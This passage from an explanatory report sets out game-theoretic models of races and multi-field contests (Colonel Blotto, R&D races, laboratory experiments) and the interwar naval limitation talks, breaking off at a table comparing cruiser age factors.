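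If B needs three wins, A loses only the intermediate prize by losing the stage, because its position would still be worth 100. A and B therefore each have 20 at stake, and B wins the stage half the time.

| Wins A needs | Wins B needs | A's stake | B's stake | B's chance of winning the stage | Average joint spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 120 | 120 | 1/2 | 120 |
| 1 | 2 | 120 | 20 | 1/12 | 11.7 |
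| 1 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 1/2 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 120 | 120 | 1/2 | 120 |

A laggard that is further behind does better in the next stage than one that is close. A leader that is one win ahead has a great deal to lose, so it defends its lead hard enough to deter most challenges. With a two-win lead, it can lose a stage and stay ahead, so it competes only for the intermediate prize.

Without an intermediate prize, B's stake is zero whether it needs two wins or three, so it gives up either way and A wins without effort. So if the players start level, whoever wins the first stage wins the race. But with any positive intermediate prize Δ, a race can pass through every combination of wins that the rules allow.

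Intermediate prizes give a player that is far behind a reason to keep spending, but they must be large to raise its chance of winning the whole race by much. Konrad and Kovenock conclude that such a player can catch up with considerable probability, which is true of the next stage but much less so of the whole race. With Δ at 20, a player that needs two wins when its rival needs one takes the final prize in 1 race in 24, and a player that needs three takes it in 1 in 48. If Δ were 100, as large as the final prize, those chances would rise to 1 in 8 and 1 in 16.

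A military competition may offer many such prizes. The first navy to put a new type of submarine into service can use it regardless of how the navy fares in other types of ship. So a power that trails overall can still have good reason to compete on a particular dimension.

### Spending more than the prize

Intermediate prizes are one reason rivals can spend more than the final prize is worth. In a race where each player starts out needing two wins and each stage carries a prize (Δ) of 20, the two players together spend 141.7 on average. They also win 141.7 on average, 100 from the final prize and 41.7 from the stages, so neither profits on average.

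In 1 race in 12, however, the loser of the first stage wins the second and ties the race. In those races, the rivals together spend an average of 120 in the first stage, 20 in the second and 120 in the deciding stage, a total of 260, while the prizes awarded are worth only 160.

Each decision was sensible when the player made it. A player can't recover its opening-stage spending by quitting, so in the decider it compares only the remaining cost with the prize. As Konrad and Kovenock put it, "sunk costs are sunk costs", so the player can be willing to compete for the same 100 a second time.

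Players can overspend even without intermediate prizes if they value the final prize slightly differently. Suppose it is worth 100 to A and 90 to B, Δ is zero, and each needs two wins. A wins the first stage 60 per cent of the time, and B then gives up. If B wins the first stage, A still has 10 to gain from drawing level, because a level contest favours the player who values the prize more. A then wins the second stage 1 time in 18, which forces a decider. Over the three stages, A could spend nearly 80, then 10, then 90, a total of nearly 180 for a prize worth 100.

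That path occurs in only 1 race in 45, and without intermediate prizes average joint spending cannot exceed the higher of the two players' valuations. But the possible excess grows with the length of the race. If each player needs n wins and their valuations are nearly equal, one player's spending can approach n times the value of the prize. Konrad and Kovenock suggest that this helps explain why some wars cost far more than what the two sides were fighting over. Political scientists have other explanations for long wars, such as each side's ignorance of the other's strength, and the model cannot be used to distinguish these from the explanation it offers.

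### Taking away the finish line

A tug-of-war is partway between a race with a fixed number of stages and one that never ends. In a simple example, two rulers start with three fortresses each. Each battle transfers one fortress from the loser to the winner, and the war ends when one ruler holds all six. The same fortress can change hands repeatedly, so there is no limit to the number of battles. Konrad finds the discouragement effect here too, and argues that it can produce violent early rounds or long periods of peace.

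In Hörner's model, the race between two firms never ends. The harder a firm works, the more likely the gap between their numbers of innovations is to move in its favour. Hörner looks for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's effort depends only on the current gap and is a best reply to the other firm's strategy at every possible gap.

Hörner finds that a firm invests in two situations. When it is sufficiently far ahead, it invests to secure a lasting lead. When it is behind, it invests to regain the lead and to stop its rival from getting too far ahead to catch. Firms therefore do not always compete hardest when they are level, even though one innovation would then put either of them in front.

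A secure lead in Hörner's model is partly like a finish line, because the leader tries to reach it and the follower tries to prevent that. No outside event marks when a lead becomes secure, but both firms in the model know the exact gap between them. Rivals who measure progress on different dimensions might disagree about whether one of them was about to gain a secure lead, and a government that misjudged the gap could fight hard to prevent a defeat that was not imminent. Hörner's firms also have a single line of innovation, so they never have to divide a budget among several fields, and they face no shared risk of disaster.

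In models of step-by-step innovation, another kind of endless race, a laggard has to draw level before it can take the lead. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) sets out a simple version in which neither firm can get more than one step ahead. If the leader innovates again, its rival automatically learns to copy the leader's previous technology, so the gap stays at one step. The leader therefore has no reason to invest, whereas a leader in Hörner's model may invest heavily because its lead can grow.

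The leader earns a profit of π and the laggard earns nothing. When they are level, each earns (1 − c)π, where c measures how fiercely they compete and runs from 1/2 to 1. At 1/2 they share the leader's profit equally, and at 1 they compete it away completely. The cost of innovating at rate r is r²/2, so each firm raises r until it equals the value of moving one step up. For firms that are level, this gives

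r = √((ρ + h)² + 2cπ) − (ρ + h)

where ρ is the rate at which they discount the future and h is the rate at which a laggard catches up for free by copying. The formula shows that r rises with c. The less two firms earn when level, the harder each tries to get ahead, which economists call the escape-competition effect.

Fiercer competition both weakens and strengthens a laggard's incentive to innovate. Drawing level brings a smaller short-run gain, but it also puts the laggard in a position to take the lead. If π is 1, ρ is 0.1 and h is 0.3, raising c from 1/2 to 1 increases a level firm's innovation rate from 0.68 to 1.07 and cuts a laggard's from 0.54 to 0.35. Firms draw apart faster and catch up more slowly, so the share of time they spend level falls from 38 to 23 per cent.

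A laggard's rate depends heavily on how patient the firms are. If ρ is 5 instead of 0.1, the firms care almost only about the near future, and the same change in c cuts a laggard's rate from 0.093 to 0.003. A laggard that expects a long race has a reason to keep trying that it would lack in a short one.

The profit that level firms earn roughly corresponds to the value that two governments place on parity. Governments that feel safe when level resemble firms with c at 1/2, and governments that feel safe only when ahead resemble firms with c at 1. By this analogy, two powers that regard parity as worthless will be level less often than two that are content with it. But the analogy leaves out fear of attack, which could make a trailing state try harder where a trailing firm would save its money.

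### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments can test these predictions more cleanly than history can, because the experimenter decides who is ahead and everyone can see the gap. In 2002, the economist Daniel Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports that he found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers, and investment did not change with the gap as the model predicted.

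Kassab and Xie ran an experiment in Montreal in which 94 people played 470 two-player races. The first player to reach 16 points won a prize worth 20, and if both got there in the same round with equal points, they split it. In each round a player could stand still for free, advance one point at a cost of 0.2, or advance two points at a cost of 0.8. If both advanced, each gained an extra point from the other's research.

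In theory, players who both start at zero should choose the highest effort throughout. They reach the finish together after six rounds and keep 5.2 each, or 10.4 in all, although they could have kept 16.8 in all by spending less. If one starts two points ahead, the other should give up immediately. The leader can then advance slowly for 14 rounds and keep 17.2, the most the pair could have earned together. By this reasoning, the players earn much more as a group when one has a clear lead.

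As the theory predicted, players who were level put in the most effort, leaders less and followers the least. In races that began far from the finish, their average effort on a scale from 0 to 2 was 1.65, 1.47 and 0.84 respectively. In races that began closer to it, the averages were 1.76, 1.54 and 0.96. Players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time.

But followers kept spending when in theory they should have stopped. Their average spending does not prove this on its own, because it includes players only one point behind, who should sometimes compete. Races with unequal starts are better evidence, because pairs in those races also wasted money when in theory they should have wasted none. The differences in effort between followers and everyone else grew in the second half of the sessions, so the players may have been learning when to give up, but a government that runs only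 one such race would not get that practice.

Aghion and colleagues tested the step-by-step model on 86 people in Zurich, most of them students. In each round, one member of a pair chose the probability of moving up a step. A 50 per cent chance cost 150 points and an 80 per cent chance cost 384. A leader earned 200 points a round and a laggard nothing. Players who were level earned 100 each in one version of the game and nothing in the other. A laggard also received 30 percentage points of probability for free, to represent copying.

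After each round the game had a fixed chance of ending, 10 per cent for some groups and 80 per cent for others, so players never knew which round would be the last. Each player said in advance how much they would invest in the first round if they were level with their rival, and how much if they were behind. The experimenters could therefore compare the two positions without worrying that better players were more often in front.

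| Effect of making parity worthless | Long expected game | Short expected game |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by players who were level | up 10 percentage points (35 per cent) | up 6 points (28 per cent) |
| Investment by laggards | down 6 points (20 per cent) | down 11 points (42 per cent) |

When being level earned nothing, level players invested more to get ahead and laggards invested less to catch up. The laggards' investment fell significantly more in the short games than in the long ones, as the theory predicts for players with little of the game ahead of them. The theory also predicts that level players will respond more strongly in the long games, but the results did not clearly support this. Their response was 10 points in the long games and 6 in the short ones, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

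In a separate experiment, 118 people played games of exactly 50 rounds, in which the gap between players could grow beyond one step. Each of two increases in competition, made by reducing the value of parity, cut the share of rounds that players spent level by about 5 percentage points. The increases also raised the leading player's final technology level, from 11.7 steps to 12.2 and then 13.5. When parity was worth nothing, laggards invested more in the early rounds than they did at the other two levels of competition, but less in the late rounds. This fits the idea that a laggard with many rounds left invests for the chance to take the lead, not just to draw level. The evidence is weaker than that from the first-round choices, because the players' own earlier decisions had determined who was behind.

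*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) reports the experiment closest to a race without a finish line. Subjects competed for multiple prizes, with uncertain research results and no fixed end. In the theory being tested, small changes in the parameters determine whether the rivals keep competing or one settles into a lasting lead, after which the two together spend less.

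The subjects' strategies changed far less than the theory predicted. In most versions of the game, the race moved towards an entrenched leader. *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008), an earlier version of the study, also reports that investment was highest when the rivals were close. Hörner's analysis shows that players who reason perfectly do not always behave this way.

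Breitmoser and colleagues found that a desire to beat the other person explained little of this. A theory of imperfect choice called quantal response fitted the results much better. It assumes that people usually pick better options over worse ones but sometimes err, more often when the mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. Each player also allows for the other's errors. Adding quantal response to the Markov perfect equilibrium reproduced the pattern of the results and most of their size.

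If real decision-makers make the same errors as the subjects, an endless race may produce a settled leader under more conditions than the exact theory predicts. The subjects could at least see who was leading, because the experimenters gave them a single agreed scale.

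## How do rivals divide their effort among many fields?

Rivals in a race with one dimension choose only how hard to compete, but when there are many dimensions they must also decide how much effort to put into each. Game theorists study this as a set of simultaneous contests over "battlefields", or fields, such as a stretch of front, a type of warship or an unsolved research problem.

The survey by Kovenock and Roberson (2010), *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, starts with a trivial case, in which the prizes for winning the fields add up and the cost of effort in one field doesn't depend on effort in the others. Each player then maximises their total payoff by maximising the payoff from each field separately. In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, each player spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. With eight such fields, each player spends 25 on every field and expects a total profit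 of 200. Learning the results of the first seven would not change how much either player spends on the eighth.

A race with many dimensions is just several races at once if spending in each field affects only that field and the prizes add up. Both assumptions often fail. Money spent on one field may be unavailable for another, and a single investment may help in every field. The prizes may not add up if a side needs to win most or all of the fields to gain anything.

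### Colonel Blotto

In 1921, the French mathematician Émile Borel described the classic case, in which two players each divide a fixed budget among several fields without seeing the other's division. Whoever puts more into a field wins it, and unspent money is worthless. Each player wants to win as many fields as possible.

Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the game's history. Borel solved the case of three equal fields and equal budgets. In a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force, Gross and Wagner named the game Colonel Blotto and solved it for two fields and unequal budgets. Nobody got much further until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson solved it for three or more equal fields and unequal budgets.

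Suppose A has 200 units to divide among eight equal fields and B has 120. If A puts 25 into each field and B knows it, B can put 30 into each of four fields and win those four. But if A knows which four B has chosen, A can put 31 into each of them, spread the remaining 76 over the other four, and win all eight. Each side has a good reply to any fixed plan of the other's, so no pair of fixed plans is stable and both must randomise, as the states in Fearon's model did. The exception is when the budgets are very unequal. If A had eight times B's budget, it could match B's entire budget in every field and, if ties go to the stronger side, win everything.

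In Roberson's solution, the amount A puts into any one field is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, with an average of 25. B puts nothing into a given field with probability 0.4. Otherwise, B's amount is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, so B's overall average is 15.

Neither side can improve on this. Against A's strategy, each unit that B adds to any field, up to 50, raises its chance of winning there by 2 percentage points. B's 120 units therefore win it 2.4 fields on average however it spreads them, as long as it puts no more than 50 into any one. A wins a field with probability 0.4 + 0.012x if it puts x units there, since B leaves the field empty 40 per cent of the time. Over eight fields and 200 units, A wins an average of 3.2 + 2.4 = 5.6 fields, again however it divides its units within the same limit. The difficult part of the proof was to show that a player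 can draw eight random amounts that follow these rules and always add up to the budget.

For budgets a and b, with b the smaller, and n fields, the general results are:

highest amount in any field = 2a/n

chance that B leaves a field empty = 1 − b/a

B's share of the fields = b/2a

They hold when b/a is greater than 2/n, which means at least four fields for a side with 60 per cent of its rival's budget. Once there are enough fields to meet this condition, adding more does not change the share each side wins.

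Kovenock and Roberson compare B's strategy to guerrilla warfare. B abandons about three of the eight fields, chosen unpredictably, so that it can compete seriously in the rest. A government in B's position would look hopelessly behind on several measures even if it were using its budget as well as possible. A would still trail on two or three.

*An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024), however, finds limits to concentration in a related game with equal budgets. Any plan that gives each field at most twice its fair share of the budget can be part of an equilibrium, but a plan that concentrates on too few fields cannot.

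### Luck and unspent money

In Blotto, the larger force on a field always wins it. Lawrence Friedman's 1958 version adds luck by making a player's chance of winning a field equal to its share of the effort there. Players then no longer need to randomise. If A puts 25 into each of the eight fields and B puts 15, B has a 37.5 per cent chance of winning each one. B therefore wins three fields on average, compared with 2.4 when the larger force always wins. If some fields are worth more than others, each side divides its budget in proportion to their value. A weaker side should therefore leave some fields empty where greater effort reliably wins, but compete in all of them where chance plays a large part.

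Both versions treat unspent money as worthless, which is true of few national budgets. Dmitriy Kvasov and Roberson worked out what happens when players can keep what they don't spend. In the example with eight fields and budgets of 200 and 120, suppose the larger force always wins and each field is worth v. The two sides then spend:

| Value of each field | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 80 |
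| 40 | 139 | 120 |
| 60 | 170 | 120 |
| 100 | 200 | 120 |

When the fields are worth little, the richer side spends no more than the poorer one. It uses its whole budget only when the fields' value, v, exceeds about 83. A government that infers its rival's plans from the size of the rival's economy may therefore expect the rival to build far more than it has reason to. *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (Kaźmierowski, 2024) shows that a Blotto game with costs is equivalent to an ordinary one with an additional field, which makes the equilibria much easier to compute.

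### Blotto in the laboratory

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2009), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, tested the same 200-to-120 case on 128 students at Purdue University. Each student divided tokens among eight boxes. For 15 rounds the larger amount always won the box, and for another 15 a lottery decided who won each box.

| Rule | Weaker side's predicted share of boxes | Actual share |
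|---|---|---|
| Larger amount wins | 30 per cent | 29 per cent |
| Lottery | 37.5 per cent | 36 per cent |

When each box went to the player who put in more tokens, weaker players often left some boxes empty, while stronger players usually put something in every box. Only 0.5 per cent of the amounts exceeded 50 tokens, the theoretical limit. In the lottery version, most players spread their tokens roughly evenly, though the amounts varied more than the theory allows.

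Most experiments on contests fit theory less well, because subjects spend too much. Subjects in this experiment couldn't overspend, since each had a fixed number of tokens and no use for leftovers. The close fit therefore supports the theory of how people divide a budget, but it is little evidence about how large a budget they would choose.

The students were also less random than they should have been. When they met a new opponent each round, the stronger players put the same amount into a given box in two consecutive rounds about half the time, and the weaker players did so about 35 per cent of the time. When they kept the same opponent throughout, both figures fell to about 20 per cent. Repetition does little harm against a new opponent, who has not seen the previous round. Rival governments are more like regular opponents, since they watch each other for decades, but a government cannot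 reshuffle its forces every round. A warship takes years to build, so governments have to stay unpredictable partly by keeping secret what they are building, rather than by randomising as players do in the model.

### Needing a majority

Now suppose the whole prize goes to whoever wins most of the fields. With three fields and equal budgets, this changes nothing in Blotto. Neither side can outspend the other in all three, so each wins either one or two, and trying to win as many fields as possible is the same as trying to win two.

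If rivals must pay for effort, luck helps decide each field, and a prize of 100 goes to whoever wins most of n fields, effort in one field affects who gets the prize only when the other fields split evenly. On each field, each player then spends the 25 they would spend in a single contest for that prize, multiplied by the probability of an even split.

| Number of fields | Chance that the others split evenly | Each player's spending per field | Each player's total spending | Each player's expected profit |
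|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 3/8 | 9.4 | 46.9 | 3.1 |

With seven fields, the same rule would have each player spend 54.7 for an even chance of winning 100, so either would do better to stay out. Tilman Klumpp and Mattias Polborn found that with seven or more fields, players randomise their total spending, spread it equally over the fields and expect no profit. Extra fields raise spending because they average out luck. Luck can decide a single contest, but a player that spends more on every field will usually win most of seven. If rivals judge who is ahead by counting measures, as the three powers in the earlier circle did, adding measures can lead each of them to spend more.

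When fields differ in value, a majority goal also changes how players should divide their effort. The Nottingham School of Economics describes work by Maria Montero and co-authors in which a field worth twice as much as another should get more than twice the resources, though players should still spread their effort widely most of the time. In their experiment, less predictable subjects did better than those who tended to repeat their choices.

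### Needing every field, or only one

A defender of a power grid or a pipeline may need to protect every part of it, while an attacker needs to break only one. Suppose there are five targets, and the larger force always wins at each. Keeping all five intact is worth 100 to the defender, and breaking one is worth 10 to the attacker. In Kovenock and Roberson's solution, the attacker does nothing half the time. Otherwise it attacks one target, chosen at random, with a force equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The defender protects all five at the same level, also drawn at random from 0 to 10.

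The attacker succeeds one time in four. It spends 2.5 on average and the defender spends 25, ten times as much. The attacker expects no net gain, while the defender expects a net gain of 50 (75 − 25). Each further target would reduce the defender's expected net gain by another 10, leaving it at zero with ten targets.

Chance again helps the weaker side. If a player's probability of winning each target equals its share of the effort spent there, the attacker spreads its effort over all five, spending about 0.6 on each against the defender's 5.6. The defender has a 91 per cent chance of holding any one target, but only a 62 per cent chance of holding all five.

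A government that refuses to trail on any measure is like a defender who must protect every section of a pipeline from a saboteur. Its rival can cause alarm with little effort by getting ahead on one measure, and the policy takes more effort as the government watches more measures. The comparison is imperfect because trailing on one measure rarely leads to the kind of disaster that a cut pipeline causes.

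Some dimensions are parts of one capability rather than separate prizes. A navy needs ships, crews and bases, and each is worth little without the others. Kovenock and Roberson describe a 2010 model by Arbatskaya and Mialon in which several inputs multiply to give one overall effort. Limiting one input for both sides tends to soften the competition because total effort then has less influence on who wins. But a limit that makes the rivals more equal can also make them compete harder.

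### Investments that help in every field

Kovenock and Roberson call an investment "infrastructure" if it raises a player's strength by the same amount in every field. Their examples are an innovative weapons system and an advanced command centre. Electricity and computing are civilian equivalents, and AI may be another.

In this model, only B can buy infrastructure. Suppose there are eight fields worth 100 each, the larger force wins each field, and budgets are unlimited. B can pay 80 for infrastructure that adds 40 units of strength in every field, which would cost 320 if bought field by field. Competition without infrastructure would leave both sides with an expected profit of zero. The option to buy it raises B's expected profit by the full saving, 320 − 80 = 240, while A's stays at zero.

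B buys the infrastructure 90 per cent of the time. A, which cannot buy it, gives up on all eight fields 30 per cent of the time and otherwise spends either less than 10 or more than 40 on each field. If A spent between 10 and 40 on a field, it would lose to B's infrastructure even if B spent nothing more there, and it would be spending more than it needed to if B had not bought the infrastructure.

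In this example, the value of winning several fields is still the sum of their prizes, but the fields are no longer separate contests. Each side, including A, which has no infrastructure, tends to be strong everywhere or weak everywhere. A lead in one field is therefore evidence of leads in others, which makes dominance more likely, as the common factor did in the earlier calculation. An outsider who adds up spending field by field will miss the infrastructure investment or assign it arbitrarily, because it belongs to no single field.

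The size of B's profit depends on A having no infrastructure of its own. Kovenock and Roberson chose the one-sided case for simplicity, but rival powers can usually copy each other's general investments eventually.

### When does it pay to open a new field?

A weaker side can sometimes gain by adding fields. Suppose A has 100 units, B has 20, and there are five fields. A can put 20 units into each, and B wins nothing. With eleven fields, A would need 220 units to do the same. By Roberson's formula, B then wins 20/200, or 10 per cent, of the fields, and adding more fields does not change that share. A side with 60 per cent of its rival's budget reaches its maximum share with four fields, so a fifth would not increase it.

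Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010), in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, turned this into a two-stage game in which both sides can add fields before the fighting starts. The weaker side does so only if the gap between the budgets exceeds a threshold, and the stronger side never does. New fields spread the stronger side's forces more thinly, so there are more places where the weaker side's small force meets an even smaller one.

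The advantage of adding fields disappears when luck plays a large part in who wins each one. In Friedman's version, B's share is b/(a + b), or one sixth in this example, however many fields there are. New fields also don't force a rival to spread its effort if it doesn't care about losing them. Britain could not ignore French submarines, so they fit the model on this point.

With more than two players, rivals may avoid one another altogether. Kovenock and Roberson report equilibria in which separate groups of players compete over separate groups of fields. A power that seems absent from one field may therefore be competing with other rivals in different fields.

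### Which research problems do rivals crowd into?

Rivals in research often crowd into the same field. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) explains this using an example with two researchers and two problems. A researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability p. Two researchers working on the same problem solve it with probability q, which is less than 2p because they partly duplicate each other's work. The more valuable problem is worth H and the other is worth L.

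Moving the second researcher to the more valuable problem adds (q − p)H to the expected total and gives up pL. It is therefore best for both to work on that problem only if

(q − p)H ≥ pL

But each researcher compares half the expected prize with what they could earn alone on the other problem. Both choose the more valuable one if

(q/2)H ≥ pL

Since q/2 is greater than q − p, the second condition is easier to meet. Suppose p is 0.5, q is 0.75, H is 100 and L is 60. If the researchers split up, the expected total is 50 + 30 = 80. If both work on the more valuable problem, it is only 75. Both choose that problem anyway, because each expects 37.5 there and would expect 30 after switching to the other. Part of the second researcher's gain comes from the first, whose expected reward falls from 50 to 37.5 when the second joins.

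Two further effects add to the crowding over time. When someone solves a problem, everyone else who was working on it has to spend resources moving to a new one, and the winner has no reason to take that into account. Good problems would also still be valuable if left for later, but researchers don't wait because others might solve them first. Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that the losses can be very large. In their model, competition reduces the total value of research to what it would be if everyone worked on the least valuable problem that anyone solves. Patents don't help because they reward solutions without giving anyone ownership of unsolved problems.

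Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find two other distortions. Firms race towards projects that are easy but less valuable, and they choose difficult ones when they can keep more of the value for themselves. To correct these distortions, a policy would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but did not. Ordinary patents and prizes don't, and may guide research poorly even when they produce the right amount of it.

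The two models differ on whether crowding is wasteful. As Hopenhayn and Squintani point out, Bryan and Lemus assume that researchers can switch problems at no cost and do not duplicate each other's work. On those assumptions, everyone should work on the most valuable problem, then move together to the next. Hopenhayn and Squintani's result holds only if researchers duplicate work or switching is costly, both of which seem likely when two governments run secret programmes on the same problem.

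In the Colonel Blotto game, the weaker player leaves some fields empty because effort there would be wasted against a stronger force. In research, however, a second researcher who takes up a problem still has a good chance of solving it first. Rivals may therefore race on fewer dimensions than were open to them and leave useful problems untouched.

### A disruptive technology that only one side has

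A new technology may give rivals another option rather than another field to compete in. Lohn (2026), in *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite*, studies this by adding a fourth move to the children's game. In the ordinary game, each player should choose each move a third of the time, since an opponent could exploit any other mix. The fourth move, Dynamite, beats rock and paper but loses to scissors.

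If both players have Dynamite, it replaces paper and neither player gains. If only one has it, the other must guard against it by playing scissors four times in nine instead of three. The holder exploits this by raising its use of rock to four times in nine as well. It plays Dynamite only a third of the time, as often as it used to play paper. The holder's chance of winning, counting a draw as half a win, rises from 50 to 55.6 per cent.

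Much of the benefit therefore comes from how the opponent reacts to Dynamite, so how often the holder plays it is a poor measure of its value. The advantage shrinks in larger games. When Lohn gives each player seven moves that each beat one opposing move, except that one player's Dynamite beats three, the holder wins only one extra round in 35. Making Dynamite beat more moves eventually adds nothing, but reducing the number of moves it draws with continues to raise its value.

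Lohn also gives the opponent a lesser Dynamite that beats only two moves. With one choice of those moves, the player with the better Dynamite keeps a smaller advantage of one extra win in 45. With another choice, the player with the lesser Dynamite has an advantage of one extra win in 56, because the lesser version beats a move that the other player cannot easily replace. A technology that beats more moves can therefore be less valuable.

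These effects are small because the opponent has a counter to Dynamite. If nothing beat Dynamite, the only player who had it would win every round. Dynamite also doesn't improve the holder's other moves, whereas infrastructure makes its owner stronger in every field. A government that gets a new technology before its rival can expect a modest advantage if the technology is one more weapon with known counters, and a much larger one if it improves everything else the government does.

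## How did naval powers try to define equal fleets?

The rules of the games in the previous section define winning, but after the First World War the largest naval powers had to negotiate a definition themselves. Navies took up a large part of national budgets, and *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) calls the navy the largest single expenditure in the United States. Governments wanted to spend less, but none would agree to stop building if that left it weaker than it thought it should be. They needed a measure of whole fleets that every side would accept.

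### Counting in tons

Naval powers first tried to define equal fleets at the Washington Conference of 1921–22. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, asked the General Board, a panel of senior officers who advised the Navy Secretary, for a "yardstick". Braisted (1991) recounts in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* that the Board took capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) as the ultimate measure of naval power. It wanted Britain and the United States each to build up to 1,000,000 tons of capital ships, and Japan to 600,000. Hughes instead proposed that all three stop building and keep their fleets at about half those levels.

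The resulting treaty limited the United States and the British Empire to 525,000 tons each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each (FCDO, 1924). The limits for the three largest fleets were therefore in the ratio 5:5:3.

Japan had reasons to accept three-fifths. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* puts its capital-ship fleet at the start of the talks at 55 per cent of the American one, and its economy at only 18 per cent. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, saw that a treaty would also limit the American fleet. The United States also promised to build no new naval bases west of Hawaii. This made the ratio more acceptable to Japan, because a fleet far from its bases is weaker than its tonnage suggests.

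Tonnage was attractive because it is easy to add up, and a bigger ship can carry more guns, armour and fuel. *Naval Tonnage*, a press report from Geneva in April 1929, reports that the American delegate Hugh Gibson called tonnage limits for each category of ship the simplest and fairest method. The General Board agreed. It thought that a ship's age was still easy to understand, but that any allowance for age or guns depended on the values someone chose.

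Even the ton had to be defined. In 1927 the British revealed that they had measured their capital ships in "legend" tons, an older unit that gave lower figures than the treaty's "standard" tons. Their battle fleet came to about 604,000 standard tons, which made the true ratio closer to 6:5:3. Hansard (1929) records the government's answer in Parliament that ships already completed kept their existing ratings under the treaty. This was a counting rule, an agreement on what counts as one unit under a limit, even if it misstates real strength.

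### The race moves to cruisers

The treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count towards the carrier limit. The powers could also improve the ships they kept. Britain and the United States quarrelled over an American plan to raise the angle of some battleships' guns so they could fire further.

The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The cap soon became the standard design, since an admiral with smaller cruisers had to expect to meet bigger ones. By 1927 the British Empire was building thirteen ships of this type and Japan was building or planning eight. The US Congress had authorised eight in 1924, and the navy had laid down two of them. Moving effort from a dimension that an agreement limits to one it leaves free is called substitution, and the cruiser race is the leading historical case.

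The cruisers' design is good evidence that the treaty shaped the competition. Captain Van Keuren, an American naval constructor, called the 8-inch cruiser "an artificial type" in 1930, because designers had given up protection to fit the speed and guns within the treaty's limit. The treaty's effect on the number of cruisers is less clear. Britain needed them to guard its trade whether or not anyone was building battleships, and without a treaty the powers might have built both cruisers and battleships.

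### Two ideas of parity at Geneva

Britain, the United States and Japan met at Geneva in the summer of 1927 to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Americans proposed a limit of 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for themselves and Britain, and three-fifths of that for Japan. They wanted most of their share in 10,000-ton ships, because the United States had few Pacific bases and its cruisers had to travel far without refuelling.

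The British had bases all over the world and very long trade routes, so they wanted more ships rather than larger ones. They asked for 70 to 75 cruisers, with a separate, strict limit on those with 8-inch guns. Hoover (1930), in *Statement About the London Naval Conference*, put the British proposal at about 450,000 tons, while Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's main authority on arms limits, calculated it at 600,000. Jones was willing to go up to 400,000, but the conference ended without agreement.

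The British and American positions on cruiser limits were both strategic. Equal tonnage with a free choice of ships suited the United States, which wanted large cruisers, while separate limits for large and small cruisers suited Britain, which wanted many small ones. *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939*, a reference article from American Foreign Relations, instead describes the dispute as a clash between British "strategic equality" and American "mathematical parity".

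The General Board also listed strengths that cruiser tonnage left out. Britain had its bases and, by American reckoning, five times as many large merchant ships it could convert into cruisers. The Board therefore argued that equal navies would still leave Britain the stronger sea power. British officers could reply that an equal number of cruisers would be spread much more thinly over their trade routes.

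In 1928 Britain and France agreed on a plan to limit cruisers with guns of seven inches or more and leave those with smaller guns unrestricted. Jones objected that this would stop the competition only in the larger-gunned cruisers, which suited the United States. By February 1929 Congress had raised the American programme to 33 cruisers built, under construction or authorised, 23 of them with 8-inch guns. The 33 ships totalled just over 300,000 tons, close to the limit the American delegates had proposed at Geneva.

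### Hoover's yardstick

That February, Jones suggested to the State Department that a formula might express the value of a small cruiser as a fraction of a large one. Each navy could then build the ships that suited it, and the formula would show whether the two fleets were equal. Gibson announced the idea at Geneva in April, a few weeks after Herbert Hoover became president. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) reports that Gibson told a British diplomat the formula was "ready in the President's safe". There was no formula. When the British asked for it in June, Gibson said Hoover had sent it back to the Navy Department for repairs.

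Henry Stimson, Hoover's Secretary of State, named displacement, guns and age as the factors for comparing fleets in a telegram of 11 July, U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929). He left out speed and protection because they depended on the other three, and he did not expect "a mathematical nicety". A later telegram in the same series used the new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as the standard, which left only the technical question of how much to discount a ship for being older or having smaller guns.

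The U.S. Navy's General Board objected to comparing different classes of ship. Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, quotes its reply that this was "unsound in principle", because the classes had different tasks and a navy's strength was more than the sum of its ships. The Board also rejected Stimson's suggestion of a 10 per cent difference in value per ton at each step between destroyers, light cruisers and heavy cruisers.

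Jones had already supplied a formula in June:

E = D × A × G

E is a ship's fighting value, and D is its displacement in tons. A is the age factor, which starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 a year. G is the gun factor, which Jones set at 1 for 8-inch guns and 0.96 for 6-inch guns.

On 1 August the Board produced its own version for cruisers, without the guns:

E = D × A, where A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7)/K

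Here n is the ship's age in years and K is a number from a table that the Board supplied. Braisted reports that the Board expected a cruiser to lose half its value by the age of 20, which requires K to be 972. If K is the same at every age, the two age factors compare as follows:

| Age of cruiser | Jones's factor | General Board's factor |
|---|---|---|
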